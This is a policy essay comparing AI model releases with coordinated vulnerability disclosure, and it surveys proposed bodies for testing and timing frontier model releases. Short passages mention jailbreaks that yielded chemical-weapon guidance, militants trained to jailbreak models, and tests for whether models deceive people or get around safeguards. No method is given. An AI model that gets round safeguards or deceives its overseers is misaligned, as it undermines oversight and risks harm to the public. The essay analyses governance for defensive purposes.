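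Group size does not explain which secrets lasted. The DNS flaw stayed secret for 14 weeks among about 150 vendors, whereas Heartbleed became public after 17 days with far fewer organisations involved. Manion's advice that larger groups need shorter embargoes is still sensible, but outsiders did more damage than members in these cases. Stricter penalties for members might have stopped Matasano's post, but they could not have stopped Flake from guessing the DNS flaw, Codenomicon from finding Heartbleed, or anyone from reading Linux patches.

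Preventing members from talking to one another also caused problems. Intel kept the Linux distributors apart, and their developers wrote competing patches that failed. The DNS vendors designed their fix together, and it mostly worked, apart from the trouble with firewalls. However, the processor flaws were much harder to fix, so we cannot tell from this comparison how many of the patches' faults came from secrecy.

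Ted Unangst, an OpenBSD developer, argues that what matters is how long users wait for a patch after a flaw is discovered, and that embargoes lengthen that wait. Embargoes do delay the start of patching, but whether this hurts users depends on what attackers know in the meantime and how quickly they can act afterwards. The DNS vendors used their 14 weeks to prepare patches for most of the internet, and there is no good evidence that anyone attacked during that time. A longer embargo on Heartbleed would have risked a third team, or a criminal, finding the same mistake before users had the patch.

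## Does the comparison with software vulnerabilities hold for AI models?

The comparison works fairly well for an AI model that finds software flaws, because organisations with early access can patch those flaws, but it works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because defenders may have nothing comparable to a patch.

People have compared AI releases with vulnerability disclosure since 2019. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, used the same comparison to criticize OpenAI, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions that suit software but may not apply to their own field.

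### When does publishing help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The balance depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a fix exists, and how fast the fix spreads. The paper is mainly about publishing research, but releasing a model also gives people new abilities, so the same factors apply.

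Attackers often find software bugs without help, because bugs are in constant supply and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. A model that finds bugs is harder to get, so most attackers would have to steal one or wait for a release. They may not have to wait long. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

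Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than publish something dangerous just because another group soon will. A coordinating body could hold rivals to that decision, but it could not delay someone who stole the work.

A government biological weapons programme can hire its own experts. A model would be most useful to people who can follow its advice but could not work out the method themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A model that answers questions and corrects mistakes brings less skilled people into that zone. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

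Attackers and vendors can both use knowledge of a software bug, and a model that finds bugs is equally useful to both. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is less useful for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus would not help a hospital much either. A model that is good at biology could also help design vaccines, so defenders would benefit somewhat from early access, but they would still have to test and manufacture the vaccines.

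Vendors can often patch a software bug within weeks, and the patch removes it completely. No patch can protect all software from a bug-finding model, but vendors can patch most of the bugs it finds. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect Firefox users from anyone who later uses a similar model to look for the same flaws, although a stronger model may find others. Some viruses have no good defence. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote, but accept that publication could be worthwhile if researchers could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

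Software fixes also spread quickly, because many programs update themselves and a website's owner can protect every visitor at once, whereas vaccines have to reach people one at a time. The large number of bugs found by AI strains the system for fixing software, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) acknowledges.

Fixes for flaws in locks also spread slowly. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal.

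Early access therefore has a clear purpose for a bug-finding model. But if Alder's model, in the earlier example, had been good at designing biological viruses instead of breaking into networks, ten weeks of early access for eighty vaccine makers would have ended long before any of them could protect the public.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. But they were writing in 2020, mostly about models that imitate people. In one of their cases, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. This worked because people trust voices they recognise, a useful habit that is hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest to fix on a large scale, so by their reasoning the comparison suits Mythos better than it suited GPT-2.

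### Where models differ from bugs

Even a bug-finding model differs from a bug in ways that matter to a coordinating body. For one, the developer that discovers what the model can do also profits from selling it, while a researcher who finds a bug usually has no stake in the vendor's sales. In a September announcement, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the most powerful of those abilities limited to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Because investors wanted growth and governments wanted caution, the developers had reasons both to understate and to overstate risks.

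Google's Project Zero can make a software vendor hurry by threatening to publish a bug. Outsiders can't set a deadline this way for an unreleased AI model, because they don't have the model and so have nothing to publish. The main outside pressure on a developer is a rival's launch, which encourages it to release sooner whether or not defenders are ready. A coordinating body would need another way to make the early-access group patch quickly.

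The danger from an AI model also comes from a general ability, whereas a software bug has a CVE number and each copy of the software either contains it or doesn't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI models have no such clear states, and that fixing one may mean retraining it or changing its intended use. When an embargo on a bug ends on time, users can install a patch that removes the bug, but a model can still hack when its staged release ends and the public gets access. Somebody therefore has to decide how much preparation is enough, or which safeguards the public version needs.

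Finally, delaying a model restricts a product as well as information. People can keep using their phones while details of a bug are under embargo, but if a developer withholds a model, everyone outside the early-access group loses its help with medicine, ordinary programming and other work. A body that considered only security would ignore these losses and delay too many models. Shevlane and Dafoe leave such benefits out of their framework and say that its results should be only one input to a decision.

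### Flaws in models that are already public

The software precedent is more useful once a model is public, because outsiders can then find its flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to apply it to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is much like a software bug, since an outsider can discover it and the developer can usually fix it on its own servers.

People who find a jailbreak have few good ways to report it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, but finders have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would rate each jailbreak, warn all the affected developers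 at once and set a limited embargo. Researchers from several American universities took a step towards this in July, when they released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking, which anyone can report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened up in this area because of outside pressure, after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests another reason to treat biology differently, since details of a biological jailbreak could help attackers while giving most defenders little to act on. But this does not justify hiding the jailbreak from other developers whose models have the same weakness.

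Cattell and colleagues propose a broader system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A developer would publish an extended model card, a document stating what its model is for and what it should and shouldn't do. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description. Outsiders would submit reports, an automated process would help reproduce the problem, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The description could expand to cover common uses the developer had not foreseen, so a developer could not escape responsibility by defining the model's purpose narrowly.

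Reports of flaws in AI models would need statistical evidence, because people expect models to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email has made an ordinary error, but an easy way to get any email past it is a flaw the developer needs to fix. Cattell and colleagues concede that AI has no agreed way of classifying such flaws, but computer security didn't either at first. CVE numbers, which identify individual vulnerabilities, began in 1999, and a shared list of types of weakness followed years later.

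This definition of a flaw leaves out the main reason for a staged release. If a developer says its model is good at breaking into networks, and it is, the model is behaving as described and there is no flaw to report. The independent panel would still be worth copying, since a coordinating body also needs outsiders who can judge evidence about a model when its developer disagrees.

### HAWK, July 2026

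Cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures, tested the old disclosure rules in 2026. The first case was HAWK, an experimental system for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Large quantum computers could break most signature systems in use today, and the US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a replacement. An international team including Leiden researchers had designed HAWK to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

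HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a serious weakness using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Mythos did, which reduced the work needed to recover a secret key for a small version of HAWK from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers had intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

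Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, four to eight weeks later, with a coordinated post to NIST's public mailing list. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

Disclosure was easy here because the designers were known and nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to patch. The attack was also easy to check because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves of another result from Mythos, an attack on a weakened version of the AES encryption standard. A coordinator that received many results that hard to check would need a lot of expert time before it could decide whom to warn.

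In July, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if an AI model broke a system that people were using, a question that soon became urgent.

### The December warnings

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in use. The NSA and two other government offices also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate, purely theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

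Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to clarify this in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said NIST's post-quantum standards did not have these weaknesses.

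Secrecy about the method did not stop people from guessing. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the older systems the NSA still tolerated that a popular type of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had preferred the same alternatives. If Valsorda is right, attackers now have a good idea of where to look, much as Halvar Flake did with the DNS flaw in 2008; if not, some engineers may replace the wrong systems first.

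The New York Times had reported on 3 December that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. But on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), and the companies' statement did not mention one.

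Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

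Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives Goldwasser's argument limited support, because both are American and have some of the world's best models. Less advanced groups might need much longer to find them. If an adversary is most likely to get an attack by stealing it, pausing the research would at least leave less to steal, but it would also delay finding out which systems need replacing. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, and outsiders can't judge that while the companies keep the dates of their discoveries secret.

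The NSA was also an unusual coordinator because, unlike CERT/CC, it breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American systems. An unpublished attack could therefore be valuable to it. It urged people to replace the weak systems, which would make such an attack less useful, but a foreign government might still reasonably want somebody else to decide how long the details stay secret.

### When the replacement takes years

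Unlike in most embargoes, the fix already existed in December. NIST had published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments had set deadlines as late as 2035 for adopting them, according to *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026). Millions of organisations still had to install the fix, which they could not do in secret.

Cryptography has an advantage because a switch to a post-quantum standard, unlike a software patch, reveals almost nothing about the attack on the old system. Officials can therefore tell everyone to switch while keeping the attack secret. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view from July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms.

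But the switch will take much longer than even the Meltdown and Spectre embargo lasted. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Hurst points out that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades. A one-year embargo could protect organisations that move as fast as the AI companies, but most of the slower ones would still be exposed when it ended.

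Some of the damage may also be irreversible. The NSA, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records in 2026 and they need to stay private for 20 years. If the hospital switches to new encryption in 2028, it protects only what it sends from then on. If a spy has already copied the 2026 records, they will stay private only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2046. Valsorda therefore advises organisations to start with the systems that keep data secret, although he thinks signatures have become urgent too.

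In the longer term, organisations can find ways to replace encryption algorithms faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap one algorithm for another as the real measure of readiness. A short embargo is enough to protect a company that can do this in a month.

Old equipment will remain vulnerable for much longer than any developer would withhold a model. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would have to stay in place until the old equipment was no longer in use, and other developers would need similar ones. The same applies to a model that could help make a biological weapon for which there is no good defence. If any developer published the weights of such a model, users could remove the safeguards.

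## What coordinating bodies have been proposed?

Most of the 2026 designs for a coordinating body focus on testing how dangerous a model is. A few would also let somebody keep a model off the market, which could deter a developer from releasing early. None of the main proposals would have the body set release dates for the whole AI industry. The 2026 designs also give little detail on which defenders should get a model first, how long they should have it to themselves, and when rival developers may launch.

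### Designs from before 2026

In 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. At the time, outside researchers often had no way to study the largest models. A developer would announce which models it could share, and researchers would apply, explaining what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would advise on each application, but the developer would make the final decision. The scheme was voluntary and covered access for research, so the board could not have delayed a launch.

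Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett went much further in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses related research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause too. They resume once they have safety measures in place and meet certain thresholds. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch would both have paused related work after Alder discovered that its model could break into office networks.

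Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another to pause, or hire the same auditor and promise by contract to pause if it found a dangerous ability. A law could also require them to pause. The shared auditor is the closest of these to a coordinating body.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers. The organisation would check whether that oversight met a common standard, but would not rule on individual models. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries the chips needed to build it. These restrictions would put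 pressure on the most permissive governments.

### Rules for early access

Of the 2026 proposals, Responsible Advanced Access draws most on computer security. Garg, Chernow and colleagues at Comcast set it out in a paper for Aspen Digital and explicitly modeled it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Its name echoes "responsible disclosure", the old term for CVD. Garg and colleagues credit CVD's predictable public rules with speeding up security work, and they want similar rules for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

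The rules would have to settle five questions, starting with who is eligible. Garg and colleagues would include organisations whose failure would do wide damage, and those whose technology makes them especially likely to find something useful. Applicants would be able to read the criteria and see how to apply, which they could not do for Project Glasswing in April.

In return for access, participants would have to keep the model secure, test it in a structured way, promptly share what they learn, and coordinate with others in their industry. Access would come in phases, so that one group could start fixing the flaws it found before the next group joined.

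Garg and colleagues suggest that existing American institutions run the process. These include a committee that advises the government on telecommunications security, the federal agencies responsible for each sector of critical infrastructure, the sectors' own coordinating councils, and NIST. In their view, these institutions already have the authority and only lack a routine for using it. Garg has led a working group at the advisory committee and co-chairs committees at the communications industry's council, so he knows how these two bodies work but also has a stake in them.

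An advisory committee mainly has the authority to bring people together. It cannot order a developer to admit a hospital to its early-access group, or to wait until the hospital has finished patching.

Garg and colleagues list what the rules should contain, such as terms of use, a definition of misuse, and penalties that everybody knows in advance, but they do not say who should write them.

The proposals are also vague about funding. Early access raises costs for infrastructure operators, who have to fix more flaws sooner, and for developers, who have to supervise more users. Garg and colleagues note that governments came to support coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) with legal protection and sometimes funding for repairs, and expect early access to need similar help.

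Responsible Advanced Access would have made Alder's choice of eighty organisations fairer and easier to defend, but it would not have stopped Birch from launching in week six. The proposed penalties appear to be for participants who misuse a model, and Garg and colleagues say the proposal does not require heavy regulation or licensing. They also do not define how capable a model must be before the rules apply, so a developer could presumably decide that its own model does not qualify.

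Agreeing on the rules could also take a long time. An international standard for disclosing security vulnerabilities came 26 years after CERT/CC was founded, whereas Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up with Mythos within a year.

### Testing bodies on the FINRA model

Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization on 25 June, 13 days after the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) presents it as a middle way between too much regulation and none. The organisation would be independent, with industry backing and federal oversight. It would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify developers' voluntary audits. Existing laws, with some updates, would cover everyday uses of AI.

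Google's organisation would therefore judge risk claims indirectly, by checking auditors' work. Developers could decline to be audited.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan in mid-July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls on the United States to create a standards body similar to FINRA, which regulates securities brokers. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Independent members would form a majority, alongside people from industry and government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power.

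The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the threshold, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier-class models with the body up to 30 days before release. Its staff would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models' abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields. They would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

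Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would decide this, what evidence they would need, or whether a developer could refuse.

Some of Hassabis's main competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, praised the plan. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

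The 30-day review would not replace a staged release. The body's testers would have the model during the review, but banks and software makers would not unless the developer separately gave them access. The review periods would also run separately for each developer. Suppose Alder gave its eighty organisations ten weeks with its model, and Birch submitted a similar model at the end of week two. Even under the compulsory version, Birch could pass its review and launch in week seven, and the eighty organisations would lose more than three weeks of their head start. The body could prevent this only if Birch's model failed the review on its own merits.

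The voluntary phase could also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would submit their models and accept a delay while careless ones could skip the review and get to market first. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry enough prestige to attract developers. That may work for a company that sells to cautious banks, but the label would probably have the least influence on the most careless developers.

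The exemption for weaker models could also cause trouble. Hassabis warned that within 18 months, open-source models could have the hacking abilities that worried people in July, plus more serious biological and nuclear ones. If the body keeps raising its threshold as the best models improve, such a model might count as ordinary and escape review. The body could avoid this by basing the threshold on the harm a model could do to people who have not yet prepared for it, rather than on how it compares with the newest models.

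### Why the government's version stalled

The Treasury was working on a similar plan at the same time. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. An independent regulator would vet AI models and, like FINRA, report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Banks that worried about AI-enabled attacks and AI companies that wanted predictable rules would help set the standards.

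The plan was a response to the June restrictions, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both called excessive. A regulator with settled procedures would at least tell them what to expect. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan in July, but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had decided how to fund the regulator, what tests it would run, or what the SEC, which has no particular expertise in AI, would do.

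Officials sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models, and shares in AI companies fell. But opponents of regulation could cite the same release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, blamed China's progress partly on Americans who wanted to require government approval for AI models.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also raised doubts with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August, though accounts of the call differ. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says he reportedly advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), which relies on a White House official's account, says that Trump made the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan, but wanted the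 regulator's leaders to share the president's preference for light rules.

By early September the White House was considering two options, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. One was a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it oversaw. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, runs for films. Ratings would give customers some information about a model's safety, but a developer could still release a model with a bad rating or none.

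The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it within the administration. The draft did not win enough support there, according to Stan, and the plan stalled.

Constantin sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after the industry talks to the White House. The timing of Zuckerberg's call fits this pattern but does not prove that the call changed the outcome. Others in the industry were pushing the opposite way. Hassabis was lobbying for a very similar body, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had praised his plan. Disagreement within the administration, which had promised not to burden AI companies, may be enough to explain the outcome.

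### The developers' own authority

With the government's plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up their own body. Hassabis's essay had prompted their discussions, according to Gold, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

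The authority would write standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026), a short Chinese news report, adds that the standards would be voluntary and that the authority would decide which models counted as frontier. The three companies were still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, who could join, and how to divide the work with existing regulators and safety organisations.

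The authority can check a developer's risk claim directly if it tests models with its own staff, but if it only certifies auditors, its judgement is limited by the access each developer gives its auditor. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the founders, and a voluntary standard does not bind companies that don't join.

Hassabis had wanted federal oversight. OpenAI had earlier explained in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the government's involvement would be useful because it has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. The Standards Authority could get some of this help by working with CAISI, the government's testing centre, but CAISI could withdraw whenever the administration changed its mind.

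The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive by late September. As of early December, the companies had apparently not announced a choice, a list of members or an opening date. They also had not set out any penalty for a developer that broke the standards or said publicly how they would fund the body, though the founders will presumably pay at first.

### The White House accord

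Trump chose to rely on an industry pledge instead of a regulator. On 29 September, he published an agreement that he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the agreement, which is better known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the text's four points. Each company promises to adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, meaning what they can do and whether they behave as their developer intends. It will give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the company, and an independent committee of its board will review internal reports on how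 well the controls are working.

The agreement creates no new body and has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the developers had already done a lot of "self-policing". The agreement also leaves room for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), though Trump still opposed any at the time. Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. The libertarian Cato Institute broadly agreed, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the agreement a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

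The Joint Commitment improves the evidence about each company's models but does not coordinate how the companies act on it. For example, a committee of Alder's board can tell Alder to wait, but it cannot make Birch wait. The promise of outside assessment could still make the Standards Authority more useful, because all six companies now need assessors, including three that are not founding the authority. The authority's certificate would be an obvious way to show that an assessor is competent. The companies would have to choose to use the certificate, since the agreement predates the authority and nobody has announced a link between them.

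### A federal agency or an international one

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency to review frontier models. It could block releases from its first day, without the voluntary phase in Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether a new type of aircraft is safe to fly. Anthropic is nevertheless helping to found the Standards Authority, perhaps because a private body is the only kind available for now.

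Amodei and Hassabis disagree partly about what should come first. Hassabis would find out whether the tests work before anyone has to pass them. A bad compulsory test could let dangerous models through while holding back useful ones, as the government arguably did with Fable 5 in June. Amodei's approach would cover the months or years it takes to develop good tests, when a voluntary scheme can do nothing about a developer that refuses to take part.

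A blocking power would be the strongest deterrent in any of the American plans. In the earlier example, an agency with this power could have stopped Birch's launch the day Birch announced it. But it would need a reason, and the best one would be that eighty organisations had not finished patching. An agency allowed to consider only whether Birch's model is safe might have to approve it, particularly if Birch had good safeguards.

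Altman proposes an international body and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The United States would lead a forum that certified countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies would have access to frontier models and markets only while they complied. The idea resembles an earlier plan by Trager and colleagues, but theirs would certify only countries and would not offer access to models as a reward.

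That reward matters most to countries without frontier models of their own. China has its own, and Kimi K3 weakened any threat to withhold American models. Losing access to American customers might still hurt a Chinese company that sells to them, but not one that gives its weights away to win users elsewhere.

OpenAI has proposed national measures as well as an international body. In June, it published a plan for an American framework. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one part of the plan as "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt rules from recent and pending state laws. On 22 September, according to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. These proposals have not yet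 produced an institution.

### Which functions each design covers

Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme comes closest to an industry-wide schedule, because if one developer's model fails a test, the other developers must stop too. It sets conditions for restarting work but does not specify which defenders get a model first or for how long. Garg and colleagues propose phased early access, but for one model at a time. Hassabis's slowdown would apply to several developers at once, but it concerns developing new models, and he does not explain how it would work. The other designs do not appear to cover scheduling.

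| Design | Judges risk claims? | Sets an industry-wide schedule? | Deters unilateral release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' review board, 2022 | Only the risks of research access | No | No; the developer decides |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Yes, through tests for dangerous abilities | No, but all developers pause together | Depends on the version, from public pressure to law |
| Trager and colleagues' international organisation, 2023 | No; it certifies countries | No | Indirectly, through trade limits on uncertified countries |
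| Responsible Advanced Access, 2026 | No | No; phases of access for each model | No; rules for participants only |
| Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, 2026 | Yes, by verifying voluntary audits | No | No |
| Hassabis's standards body, 2026 | Yes, by testing models | No; up to 30 days of review for each model, and an undefined power to coordinate a slowdown | Not at first; later, by keeping models that fail out of the US market |
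| Treasury-backed regulator, 2026 (stalled) | Yes, but its tests were undecided | No known plan | Undecided |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Through standards and certified auditors; its own testing is undecided | No known plan | No known penalties |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 (signed) | Each company arranges its own assessment | No | Only by moral pressure |
| Amodei's federal agency, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, by blocking releases in the United States |
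| Altman's international body, 2026 | Partly, by certifying companies and safety standards | No | Yes, by withholding models and markets |

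## How would a body judge whether a model is dangerous?

A coordinating body would hear claims that a model is too dangerous to release and claims that it is safe enough. A demonstration can provide strong evidence of danger, since a model that breaks into a test network can also break into similar networks. Testers can't prove safety this way because the claim covers every user, every prompt and every tool that somebody might connect to the model, so they can only look for problems and report how thoroughly they searched.

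The body has to ask what people could do with the new model that they can't do already, and whether the likely victims are prepared. Even a successful break-in doesn't show that releasing the model would do harm, because attackers may already have another model that can do the same thing. Anthropic made this argument in defence of Fable 5 in June.

Developers have reasons to overstate a model's danger and reasons to understate it. Calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound very capable, and frightened companies will pay for early access. A claim of danger can also hold back competitors, as Alder's held back Birch in the earlier example. But a developer that persuades the body its model is safe can start selling it to everyone. The developer may sincerely believe the model is safe, because the people who build safeguards test them against the attacks they have thought of.

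Anthropic made both claims within about two months, the first about Mythos Preview and the second about Fable 5. Both can be true, but a body would have to test a model's abilities and its safeguards separately to check them.

### The steps of an assessment

The body would need to set a threshold before it sees any results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same verdict, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept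 Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Thresholds like these describe what people could do with a model, so they don't go out of date when scores rise. But no score settles whether a model has crossed one, and a developer that writes its own threshold can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research. Both changes may have been justified, but outsiders had no vote on them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A threshold set by the body would apply to both companies.

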